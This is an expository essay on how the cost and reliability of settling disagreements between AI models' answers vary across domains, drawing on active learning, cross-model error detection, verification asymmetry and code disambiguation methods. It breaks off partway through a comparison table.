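# How the cost of settling a disagreement between AI models varies across domains

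## Disagreement between models and who settles it

AI models often give different answers to the same question. Anyone who wants to act on one of those answers needs a way to choose between them, and that way depends on the question.

Suppose two models each write a function that returns the number of days in February for a given year. For 1900, one function returns 29 and the other 28. A programmer can run both in under a second, see that they differ, and check the calendar rule. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 28 is right.

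Suppose two models disagree about whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from zero up. One answers yes and attaches a proof, while the other answers no and gives n = 40 as a counterexample. A pocket calculator is enough to settle this, since 40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Without a counterexample, it would take much more work, because someone would have to check the proof line by line or write it out in a formal language for a proof checker such as Lean, a program that mechanically verifies each step.

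Disagreements about dates tend to be easy to settle. If one model gives 1941 as the year the United States entered the Second World War and another gives 1942, a reader can find the correct date, December 1941, in any encyclopedia.

Disagreements over treatment plans are hard to settle. For a sixty-year-old with a torn knee cartilage, one model may recommend surgery and another three months of exercise. Nobody can check the answer by running a program, and no reference work has an entry on this patient. Doctors can give opinions, but they may disagree too. A clinical trial can compare average results over hundreds of patients, but it is expensive and takes years. Even waiting to see how the patient does will not fully settle the question, because the patient gets only one treatment and nobody sees what the other would have done.

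### What counts as a disagreement

Two or more models disagree when their answers to the same question cannot all be right, or lead to different actions. A settlement is a procedure that ends the disagreement with a verdict on which answer, if any, is right. Running a test, using a calculator, checking an encyclopedia and consulting a panel of doctors are all settlements. Each verdict has a settlement cost, which includes the running cost, a share of the setup cost and the delay, and each has some chance of being wrong.

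Models often give the same answer in different words. "1941" and "December 1941, after Pearl Harbor" agree, but a program that compares the text character by character will report a conflict. The usual fix is to compare meanings instead. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) sampled several responses from each of five models and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. They measured disagreement as how much more a model's responses resemble one another than they resemble other models' responses.

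Disagreements between acceptable answers are harder to filter out. Five models that summarise the same article will produce five different summaries, and all five may be fine. Hamidieh and colleagues' measure separated right from wrong answers best on tasks such as German-to-English translation, where models that are right tend to give much the same answer. It did badly on XSum, a collection of news articles to summarise, where valid responses differ as much as faulty ones do.

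Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem. "When did the Second World War end?" has one answer for Europe (May 1945) and another for the Pacific (September 1945), and the easy remedy is to ask which was meant. A model that answers 1946 is wrong on either reading. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) applies this distinction in training a classifier to detect ambiguous questions. It mixes an invented answer, right in form but false, with the valid ones, and the classifier must learn not to treat the false answer as a sign of ambiguity.

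The definition mentions actions because of cases like the knee patient's. Both plans may be medically defensible, but the patient can follow only one at a time, so someone still has to choose.

### Query by committee

The idea of seeking hard-to-get answers only where easily obtained ones conflict is much older than language models. It comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which examples a human should label. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed the method that gave the idea its name.

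Their committee consists of an even number of "students", simple classifiers that answer yes or no. All the students learn from the same labelled examples, and each is a rule picked at random from those that fit every label so far. The algorithm looks for an input on which half the students answer yes and half answer no, and sends it to a "teacher" who knows the right label. The new label joins the training set, and the students learn again before the next query. An even split is the best input to ask about because either answer eliminates about half of the remaining rules, which gives about one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no label can carry.

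Seung and colleagues illustrated the gain with a guessing game. The teacher holds a secret number between 0 and 1 and replies "higher" or "lower" to each number the learner names. If the learner names numbers at random, the average error after P replies is 2/(3(P + 2)), or about 5.6% after ten. A very large committee would in effect always name the midpoint of the remaining interval, so each reply would halve the error, leaving about 0.03% after ten.

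As the students improve, they disagree less often, so the algorithm has to screen more inputs to find one they disagree on. The time this takes grows as the inverse of the error. The extra work does not fall on the teacher, but the method is worthwhile only if inputs are easy to screen and labels are hard to get. The 1992 paper proposed the method for such cases.

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, reduced the committee to two members and proved general bounds for it. Their version is short enough to state in full:

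1. Draw an unlabelled input at random.
2. Pick two rules at random from those that fit all labels so far, and let each predict the label.
3. If the predictions match, discard the input and draw another.
4. If they differ, request the true label and drop every rule that conflicts with it.

The algorithm stops once the models agree on enough inputs in a row. The required number is (1/ε) ln(π²(n + 1)²/3δ), where ε is the error the user will tolerate, δ is the accepted chance of failure and n is the number of labels obtained so far. For an error of 1%, a 5% chance of failure and 50 labels, the models must agree on about 1,205 inputs in a row.

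This stopping rule relies on agreement as evidence of correctness. That is justified within the theoretical model, where the true rule is a random draw from the same pool as the two committee members. On average, the members therefore differ from each other exactly as often as one of them differs from the truth, so a long run of agreement means that errors are rare. This does not hold for two language models, because they learned from overlapping text and the truth is not a third draw from the same pool.

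### Measuring a split vote

With two members a vote is either split or not. Larger committees need a scale, and Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (1999), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, supplied one that is still common, normalised vote entropy. If k members vote on an input e, and V(c, e) of them choose class c out of a set C of possible classes, then

$$D(e) = -\frac{1}{\log \min(k, |C|)} \sum_{c} \frac{V(c,e)}{k} \log \frac{V(c,e)}{k}$$

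The sum is the entropy of the vote, and the fraction in front scales it so that the largest possible value is 1. For four members and two classes, with logarithms to base 2, that fraction equals 1 and the arithmetic is quick:

| Vote | Calculation | D |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | −(1 × log 1) | 0 |
| 3–1 | −(0.75 × log 0.75 + 0.25 × log 0.25) | 0.81 |
| 2–2 | −(0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5) | 1 |

A single dissenter takes the score most of the way to its maximum. The score also depends on the number of possible answers. With four or more, the same four members score 1 only if they all answer differently, and a 2–2 vote falls to 0.5.

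Vote entropy measures how much the models' votes are split, not how uncertain each model is. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan give the example of a machine that flips coloured coins. Four models estimate the chance of heads for a red coin at 55%, 55%, 60% and 60%. Each is close to undecided, but all four vote heads, so the entropy is 0. For a blue coin, the estimates are 45%, 45%, 55% and 55%. The models are individually hardly more uncertain, but their vote splits 2–2.

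### The label that is always there

All of this work counts labels, which makes sense only if every label is equally accurate and costs the same. Freund and colleagues define their source of labels as "an oracle that generates the correct label", and they list noisy labels among the problems they leave open. Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, pointed out that active learning had assumed an oracle that is never wrong, always answers, is the only one available and always charges the same. Their method drops all four assumptions and chooses the oracle and the question jointly, within a budget. *Cost-Accuracy Aware Adaptive Labeling for Active Learning* (2021) still described traditional frameworks as assuming a fixed cost and perfect accuracy for every label, although online workers differ in both.

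The assumption does little harm for a single task with a single pool of annotators, but it fails badly across domains. A 2–2 vote on the February function and a 2–2 vote on the knee patient have the same entropy, but the question about the function takes a second to settle, while the one about the patient may take a trial lasting years and still leave the doctors divided. Vote entropy can rank questions by how much the models differ, but it doesn't show what it would take to get an answer or whether anyone can supply one.

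### Routing, and the errors it lets through

Disagreement-based routing applies the committee idea to finished answers. The user accepts the answers the models agree on and sends the rest to a more expensive judge, such as a stronger model, a test suite or a human expert. If the models differ on a share d of the items (the disagreement rate) and each verdict costs c, judging costs an average of d × c per item, instead of c if the judge reviewed every item.

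Routing resembles query by committee but treats the items the models agree on differently. Freund and colleagues' algorithm discards these items, so a mistake among them means little more than a missed chance to learn, whereas a router passes them on to somebody who will rely on them. Routing is therefore vulnerable to errors that all the models share, which no disagreement reveals and which hardly affect the original method.

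### Disagreement as an error signal

Several papers from 2026 argue that disagreement between models is a good sign of error and can be measured without labels. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) makes the argument most directly. It targets confident errors, which a model's own uncertainty can't reveal because that uncertainty is low. Its method is to run a second model, the verifier, on the first model's answer and measure the probability that the verifier assigns to each token. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B dates the American entry into World War II to 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns that token a low probability.

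They call the measure cross-model perplexity. For an answer of T tokens (the word fragments that models process), it is

$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_v(t)\right)$$

where $p_v(t)$ is the probability the verifier gives to token t, in view of the question and the answer so far. The verifier writes nothing, which keeps the check cheap.

Gorbett and Jana graded the signal by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, where chance is 0.5. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems (0.62 compared with 0.58), and on trivia questions without a supporting text, the model's own uncertainty did slightly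 better.

The simplest test of disagreement, in which the verifier wrote its own answer and a program compared the two, raised the AUROC on GSM8K further, to 0.90, though generating an answer can take ten to a hundred times as much compute as reading one. The 0.90 probably overstates how well the method works. In some of the GSM8K pairs, the verifier solved 90% of the problems and the first model fewer than 40%, so when their answers differed, the weaker model was nearly always wrong. The verifier was at least as accurate as the first model in every pair. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and it is unknown how well the figures carry over to the leading systems of late 2026.

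The MMLU results show that a stronger checker is not always necessary. The size of the accuracy gap was almost unrelated to the signal, and some of the best pairs were models of equal size from different developers. On trivia, a stronger checker helped, presumably because a model of similar strength often lacks the same facts. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-7B checked trivia answers from Mistral-7B, which was only slightly less accurate, and the AUROC fell to 0.42, worse than chance.

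Computing the score requires no labels, but a high score indicates only that one of the two models is probably wrong. Someone still has to find out which one, and what the right answer is. Gorbett and Jana therefore propose using the score to decide which cases get costlier checks such as human review.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence

Disagreement between models is a decent sign of error, but logic does not make agreement an equally good sign of truth. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that two experts who disagree cannot both be perfect, while two who agree on everything might have any score. Suppose two models answer ten true-or-false questions. If they differ on three, exactly one of them is wrong each time, so they have made at least three errors between them and at least one has scored eight or less.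 If they match on all ten, both may have scored ten or both may have scored zero.

How much agreement is worth therefore depends on how far the models' errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept shares a and b of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share that both accept is

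$$ab + \rho\sqrt{ab(1-a)(1-b)}$$

Suppose that, out of 1,000 false claims, one model accepts 100 and another accepts 50. If their errors are independent, they share 5 mistakes, and disagreement exposes the other 45 of the better model's 50. If their errors overlap as much as possible, they share all 50, and disagreement exposes none of them. At a correlation of 0.25, which is about the level measured between models' written verdicts, they share roughly 21, and disagreement exposes 29. Each model's accuracy is the same in all three cases, so a user can't tell from accuracy alone how far to trust the models when they agree.

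Agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers, mostly to test how well a model's agreement with itself over repeated samples predicts correctness. The correlation was positive in every condition but never above 0.6. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a graduate-level science question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller, exploratory comparison, GPT and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong option more often than chance would explain.

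*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined the science questions on which every model in a panel gave the same wrong answer, and traced the genuine errors to shared conventions or assumptions. In one chemistry problem, all the models reported an enthalpy per mole out of habit. Adding another model with the same habit would have made the panel look more certain without correcting the answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes giving less weight to the votes of judges whose errors are correlated, but the right discount depends on the pattern of shared errors, and the paper uses a small set of trusted labels to choose the method. Those labels cost money, and some of them must cover items on which every model agreed.

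## What a settlement costs and what it is often confused with

A trusted label, a test run and a clinical trial all buy the same thing, a verdict on which answer is right, so one formula can cover their prices. The settlement cost of a disagreement is

$$c = \frac{F}{n} + v + w\,t$$

F is the setup cost incurred before the first verdict, such as the cost of writing a test suite or recruiting a panel of doctors. It is divided across n, the number of disagreements the setup eventually settles. v is the running cost of each verdict, such as computing time or a reviewer's fee. The last term is the cost of delay, where t is the time until the verdict arrives and w is the cost per unit of waiting to the person who needs the answer.

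Suppose a company spends $2,000 on a test suite for functions that calculate sales tax. Settling a disagreement then takes one run, which costs $0.001 and finishes at once. Including setup, which is nearly all of the cost, each verdict costs about $0.20 if models disagree about such functions 10,000 times and about $200 if they disagree ten times. A programmer who charges $5 per disagreement and needs no setup would cost less for fewer than about 400 disagreements.

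Delay can cost more than everything else combined. Suppose a reviewer charges $50 to decide which of two database changes is safe, and takes two days. If each day of delay to a product launch costs $300, settling the disagreement costs $650 in total. If nobody needs the answer until next month, it costs only the $50 fee. The cost of waiting depends on the user's situation, so settling the same disagreement can cost two people very different amounts.

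People also repeat the work of reaching the same verdict. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers. An author structures an argument once, but every reader or reviewer who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If forty laboratories privately settle the same disagreement, they do the work forty times. If one of them publishes the verdict and its evidence, the others only have to find and read them.

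### Cheap verdicts that are wrong

A coin toss can settle a disagreement at no cost, but when exactly one of two answers is right, it picks that answer only half the time. A settlement cost therefore means little without the verdict reliability r, the probability that the settlement gives the right verdict.

Cost and accuracy trade off against each other. Suppose one method costs $1 per verdict and is right 80% of the time, while another costs $20 and is right 99% of the time. Over 100 disagreements, the second method costs $1,900 more and avoids 19 wrong verdicts, or $100 per error avoided. It is worth using if acting on a wrong verdict does more than $100 of damage, which is usually the case for a disagreement about a drug dose but rarely for one about a pub quiz answer.

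### Costs that vary within one domain

Any single figure for a domain is an average. In research on active learning, Settles, Craven and Friedland (2008) found that labelling time could vary considerably between items and between annotators. *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation* (Haertel, Ringger and colleagues, 2008) compared methods by the hours annotators would need, rather than by the number of labels. On the task of tagging parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, active learning reached 96.5% accuracy with 77% fewer hours than labelling randomly chosen text.

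This variation matters especially for disagreements because the items on which models differ are not a random sample. If an annotator takes 20 seconds to label an ordinary sentence and a minute to label a disputed one, a budget that allows 20 seconds per sentence will cover only a third of the disputed ones.

### Difficult questions

A question can be very hard to answer but very easy to settle. Finding the prime factors of a number with hundreds of digits may take months of computing, but if two models propose different pairs of factors, multiplying each pair quickly shows whether either gives the number. Anyone can guess which of two shop layouts will sell more bread, but finding out takes weeks of trading.

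A problem's difficulty has more to do with how reliably a disagreement over it is settled than with the cost of settling it, and even the link to reliability is partial. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers without an answer key. They rated a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. The judges recognised right answers more often on easier problems, but their chance of catching a wrong answer had no predictable relation to difficulty. It depended more on which model had made the mistake, since errors by strong models were harder to detect than errors by weak ones.

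A more expensive judge did not always help. When strong models had written the answers, GPT-4o was little better as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the easiest and hardest problems. All of these models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, but if the pattern still holds, a fixed judge will become less reliable as the models it judges improve.

### Asymmetry of verification

The best-known account of why some answers are easy to check is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to fill in but only moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to build a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works.

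Wei also lists cases where the asymmetry disappears or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

*VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how much work it takes to verify misinformation written by language models, gives costs for the essay case. With two cheap models, Qwen3.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, an article cost about 0.1 cents to generate and more than 20 cents to fact-check, a ratio above 100. This ratio is partly due to the prices the benchmark uses. The benchmark charges 2.5 cents per web search, so eight searches cost 20 cents, and it prices the checker's input and output at the rates of a more expensive model, Sonnet 4.6. Even without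 the searches, checking cost more than generating. But the fact-checking cost covers a whole article, and settling a disagreement between two models about one date in it requires checking only that date.

When checking answers costs much more than generating them, making generation cheaper hardly helps. Suppose a laboratory has $1,000 to spend on candidate materials that cost one cent each to generate and $5 each to check. It can generate and check 199. Free generation would raise that to 200, whereas halving the cost of checking would raise it to 398. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery by AI, concludes more generally that verification limits the pace of discovery when it costs far more than generation. A laboratory could also generate many candidates, rank them, and check only the most promising. *NOVA* gives no universal rule for dividing the money between generation and checking,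 because the best split depends on how well the ranking picks out valid candidates.

Wei points out that people can improve the asymmetry by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases show whether a program works without anyone having to read it line by line. In the formula, both raise F to lower v, which is worthwhile only if n is large enough.

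The essay then names five properties that make a task easy to train AI on. Four of them bear directly on the cost or reliability of a settlement:

| Wei's condition | Meaning | Role in settling a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Without it, r has no clear meaning |
| Fast to verify | Checking a solution takes a few seconds | Keeps v and t low |
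| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Lets n grow without a queue |
| Low noise | The check closely tracks the quality of the solution | Raises r |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | Helps only when no answer is fully right |

The properties spell out what Wei calls "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei reasons that anyone who can verify solutions can build an environment in which a model learns by trial and error. As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei acknowledges that a benchmark that is hard to verify would have difficulty becoming popular, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks.

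A check that is too expensive for training can also be worth paying for to settle a single disagreement. Training may need millions of verdicts, so a $500 expert opinion is useless for that, but it may be a bargain for someone who wants to know which of two models is right about the foundations of a house. If verifier's law is even roughly true, models will improve fastest where verdicts are cheap. They should then make fewer mistakes there, which is awkward for routing because the disagreements that remain will increasingly be the expensive ones.

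### Is verification easier in general?

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the common intuition that verifying a solution is easier than generating one rests on a selection effect. The intuition comes from computer science, particularly from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Most experts believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to verify. Wentworth argues that this shows only that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy.

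Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Generating such a program is trivial, but verifying that a program halts is impossible in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

The first objection in the comments was that people who delegate work rarely face the general case. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit. Someone who asks for a program that halts and gets an incomprehensible one can ask for a clearer one. The reply was that this fails against an adversary looking for whatever will fool the checker. On this view, reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent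 to review. The objector answered that if including an error carried the same penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either.

Other commenters thought the halting example unfair because the program comes without evidence. If its author also supplies a readable proof that it halts, checking becomes easy. Similarly, a large number that is the product of two primes is easy to make but very hard to recognise unless its maker supplies the primes. This objection seems right, so how hard an answer is to verify depends on what comes with it as well as on the question.

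In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues from practical cases, noting that choosing a smartphone is much easier than building one. He grants that cryptography has exceptions to this pattern, since encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and asks whether any exist among the tasks people actually want AI to do.

Nobody has settled this question. Wentworth returned to it in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which contrasts Wentworth's view with that of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who expects verification to be much easier in most fields. One reader found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether answers are usually easy to verify, and suggested looking for everyday questions that people holding the two views would answer differently.

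### Choosing between two answers

That debate is about verifying a single answer. A disagreement involves at least two answers, and the second can reduce or increase the work of settling it.

Settling a disagreement takes less work than verifying a whole answer when only the difference needs study. Suppose two models give totals for Wei's 900-digit sum that differ in a single digit. You can find the correct digit by adding that column and any carry into it. For random numbers, the next column to the right is enough to determine the carry nine times out of ten. This takes a few seconds, whereas verifying the whole sum takes as much work as solving it. But the check covers only the disputed digit, so the winning total is still wrong if both models made the same mistake elsewhere.

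A disagreement can also replace a vague claim with a specific one. Confirming that a program has no security holes is very hard, because a hole could be anywhere. But if one model calls the program safe and another says that an attacker can get in through the login form, a tester can try that attack. Commenters on Wentworth's post stressed that a flaw is easy to verify once someone points it out, even if it was hard to find. If the attack works, the disagreement is settled, but if it fails, the tester has learned only that the second model was wrong about the login form, not whether the program is safe.

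If both answers could be wrong, the user may have to check both. Suppose verifying one answer costs $10, and the first model is right 50% of the time, the second 30%, and neither 20%. It makes sense to check the first model's answer and stop if it is right, since the other must then be wrong. Otherwise, the user has to check the second answer too. This costs $15 on average, and 20% of the time the user pays $20 to learn that both answers are wrong. If the user knew that one of the two was right, checking one answer for $10 would always be enough.

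Verification may not decide the matter at all if both answers are acceptable, as with the knee patient's two treatment plans.

### Expensive checks and missing ones

People call tasks "hard to verify" for different reasons. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on evaluating AI systems, calls a task fuzzy if it is hard to evaluate, which can be because the goal is unclear or because success is hard to check even when the goal is clear.

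Suppose a school asks two models how many timetables would satisfy all its constraints, and they give different numbers. Counting the timetables might take a computer weeks, but everyone agrees that the count would settle the question. Now suppose the school asks which timetable is fairest to the teachers. More computing won't help, because the staff have never agreed on what fair means. Somebody first has to choose a criterion, such as the fewest idle hours between lessons, and no check can make that choice for them. Once they have chosen, a program can compare the timetables in a second.

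When an agreed check exists but takes a lot of money or time, c is high, but r still has a meaning and a user who can spend that much can get a verdict. Many of these checks become easier with time. A forecast for next June will take almost no effort to check in July, and a business plan is easier to judge after six months of sales. When there is no agreed check, a committee vote will still end the argument at a known cost, but nobody can say how often such votes are right because there is nothing to compare them with.

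The economist Tom Cunningham divides questions differently in *LLM verification* (2025). He argues that verification takes little effort where the ground truth is human judgement and a lot where it lies in the world. This distinction explains differences in cost well, since a reader can say within a minute which of two paragraphs is clearer, while a vaccine needs a trial. It explains reliability less well, because another reader may prefer the other paragraph, and a third opinion is just as quick to get but doesn't make either of them wrong.

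### Why checking may stay expensive

Answers have become much cheaper, and verdicts might be expected to follow. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a theoretical reason to expect the two prices to move apart. They model the cost of automating a task, c_A, and the cost of having a human verify the result, c_H:

$$c_A = \frac{H}{K\,(A + P)} \qquad\qquad c_H = \frac{W\,t_{fb}}{S}$$

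In the first equation, H stands for the complexity of the task, K for computing power, and A and P for public and private knowledge. As computing power and knowledge grow, the cost of automation falls. The second equation doesn't include computing power. In it, W is the verifier's wage, S is the verifier's experience, and t_fb is the feedback delay, the time it takes to find out whether the result was right. That delay is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling and years for an investment in a start-up.

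Experience can lower the cost of verifying because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it. But experts are scarce, and their wages may rise faster than their skill. If wages grow as experience to the power 1.5, a verifier with four times the experience earns eight times as much, so the verdict costs twice as much even if they reach it in a quarter of the time. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease". They also expect the supply of experts to shrink, since people gain experience by doing the junior work that AI is taking over.

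The model then compares each cost with a limit. A firm automates a task if c_A is below the human wage, and can afford to verify the result if c_H is below a budget B, the most it will pay for the check. This gives four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

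The runaway risk zone is the troubling one because firms there have a reason to use the output unchecked. Its size depends partly on the law. A firm that has to pay for its mistakes, as in healthcare or finance, will budget more for checking and hire experts. Firms budget less and check less when the harm falls on other people or shows up late.

The paper offers no measurements of either cost. Everything in its equation for verification scales with the feedback delay, so there is no separate term for setup or reading time. The equation also includes the expert's wage for the whole delay, although an investor who waits five years for a result does other work in the meantime. Catalini and colleagues justify this by treating verification as a form of insurance, in which the expert remains answerable until the truth is known. That suits an auditor who signs off accounts, but a user who only wants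 to know which of two models is right bears just the cost of waiting, w·t, and the cost of the check itself, which may be far less than the expert's wage for the whole delay.

AI can also do the checking. Catalini and colleagues allow for this by capping the cost of verification at a figure that falls as computing power grows, so more and more tasks appear affordable to verify. They warn that if the checking model shares the blind spots of the model that did the work, the checks will create false confidence. Then r falls along with c, but the firm's accounts show only the saving.

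## Disagreements about code that can be run

Suppose a school asks two models for a function that rounds a pupil's average mark, on a scale from 1 to 4, to a whole number. Both functions turn 2.4 into 2 and 2.6 into 3. They agree on every other mark too, except 2.5, where one returns 2 and the other 3. Each follows a common convention. Python's built-in rounding sends a half to the nearest even number, while JavaScript's sends it up. (The conventions coincide at 1.5 and 3.5, where the even number is also the higher one.)

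Settling this disagreement requires finding the mark on which the functions differ and deciding which output is right. A computer can find that mark, 2.5, instantly by running both functions on all 31 marks with one decimal place. Deciding whether the correct output is 2 or 3 requires a test oracle, which is whatever determines a program's correct output for a given input. Here, the oracle is the school's marking policy or, if the policy doesn't mention halves, the person in charge of it.

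### Finding an input that separates two programs

Programmers call an input on which two programs give different outputs a distinguishing input. The usual way to find one is differential testing. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, use it to choose among several programs that a model has written for the same request. Up to the choice itself, their method has four steps:

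1. Ask the model for several programs that meet the same description.
2. Pick one of them and run a fuzzer on it. A fuzzer generates inputs automatically, and a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps those that reach parts of the code no earlier input has reached.
3. Run every program on the inputs the fuzzer has kept.
4. Compare the outputs. Wherever they differ, at least one program has a fault, provided the description allows only one correct output.

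The method doesn't need an existing test suite, and it makes no model calls after the first step. In total, it took about 20% as long as earlier selection methods when He and colleagues ran the models on their own machines, and about 5% as long when they reached the models over the internet.

The weak point is the choice of inputs, because two programs that agree in a quick round of testing may still disagree on an input that wasn't tried. Coverage guidance helps when different inputs run different parts of the code. But a function that only calls Python's built-in rounding has a single line, which runs for every mark, so coverage doesn't help the fuzzer pick out 2.5 rather than 2.4. Trying every mark works when there are 31 of them. With two decimal places there are 301, and a hundred random tries would include 2.50 only about 28% of the time.

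### Where the right output comes from

Some inputs that distinguish two programs need no further study. If one program crashes on 2.5 and the other returns a number, we can tell that the first has a fault without consulting the marking policy.

An older system can also serve as the standard for correct behaviour. When a company moves its database from one product to another, the new code is supposed to behave as the old code did, so engineers can run both and compare the results. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes AI models converting code from Oracle's database to PostgreSQL, a free alternative. The team checked 216 converted units against a real Oracle database, and 108 were demonstrably correct. Each further comparison takes only computing time, but any bugs in the old system will be counted as correct behaviour.

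New code usually has no earlier version to compare it with, so a disagreement about what it should do has to be settled from the specification. Suppose a school asked for marks "rounded to the nearest whole number", and two models disagree about whether 2.5 should become 2 or 3. The specification doesn't settle this, because 2 and 3 are equally near to 2.5. Only the school can decide, and it may answer within a minute or, if it is closed for the summer, not until September.

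### Asking the owner one question

Several methods try to get that decision with as few questions as possible. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) describes one of them, TiCoder, which samples several programs, writes test inputs, and runs the programs on them to get candidate outputs. It ranks the resulting tests by how evenly they split the programs into those that pass and those that fail, then asks the user to accept or reject the top one. The school might see a test in which 2.5 gives 3. If it accepts, TiCoder discards every program that returns 2.

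The system ClarifyGPT also runs sampled programs until their outputs differ. It then has a model compare the programs and ask about the difference, for example how the function should treat marks exactly halfway between two whole numbers.

An even split is best for much the same reason that an evenly divided committee gave the most informative query in active learning. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, work this out for questions in words. Suppose that n candidate programs are equally likely to be what the user wants, and that a question divides them into groups, with n_a programs compatible with answer a. The uncertainty that remains after the answer is, on average,

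$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_a n_a \log_2 n_a$$

With eight candidate programs, the uncertainty starts at 3 bits. A question that divides them four and four leaves 2 bits, so three questions that each halve the remaining programs would identify one. A question that divides them seven and one leaves 2.46 bits on average. Kobalczyk and colleagues' method samples programs, has the model propose several questions, and asks the one with the highest expected gain after subtracting the cost of getting an answer.

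The calculation gives every candidate program equal weight because the reading a model produces most often may not be the one the user intended. But the result still depends on which programs the model writes. If seven of eight sampled programs round 2.5 up, a question about how to round halves removes only 0.54 bits of uncertainty on average and may rank below a question about something the school doesn't care about.

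### Multiple-choice questions

A yes-or-no question can at best halve the candidates, whereas a question with four options can remove three quarters of them. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, built a tool called Socrates around multiple-choice questions. In their running example, a user named Alice wants a program that blurs every face in her photographs except her own. She supplies one edited photograph, but in it she is the only person smiling and the only one with blonde hair, so a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling fits just as well.

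Earlier tools would pick another photograph from Alice's collection for her to label, which is tedious if the photograph shows thirty people. Socrates instead looks for a condition under which as many pairs of candidate programs as possible must behave differently, and describes that condition in words. Alice reads about an imaginary photograph of herself and two others, one smiling but not blonde and the other blonde but not smiling, and picks which faces should stay clear. The tool groups the programs by what they would do with this photograph, merges the groups into at most four of roughly equal size, and offers her one option for each.

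Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on editing and searching images and on transforming tables and JSON files (a common format for structured data). Socrates found the intended program every time, while earlier methods failed on up to 36% of the tasks. Users answered its questions 38% more accurately, in a similar number of rounds. Socrates can find the intended program only if it is among the candidates at the start.

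### Too many questions and too few

Methods that ask clarifying questions only when sampled programs differ can fail in two ways. They ask pointless questions when a program differs because of an ordinary bug, and they ask nothing when all the programs are based on the same reading of an unclear request.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with the pointless questions. Its method lists possible questions and writes two plausible answers to each. It drops questions that don't concern the program's behaviour or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven inputs. It keeps the question only if, on some input, at least two of the three programs for each answer agree on an output and the two outputs differ. A bug in a single program is therefore unlikely to produce a question. For the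 school, the three programs that round halves up would return 3 for 2.5 and the three that round halves to even would return 2, so the method would keep the question about halves as long as 2.5 is among the inputs.

Fang and colleagues compared four methods on 419 unclear programming tasks and 80 clear ones, with at most five questions per task. A judge model matched them against a list of the questions each task needed. The table gives averages over four coding models. Its last column assumes each question takes two minutes of the user's time.

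| Method | Share of its questions that were needed | Share of needed questions it asked | User's minutes per needed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 42% | 19% | 4.8 |
| Ask-or-Assume (a second agent reviews the decision) | 33% | 24% | 6.1 |
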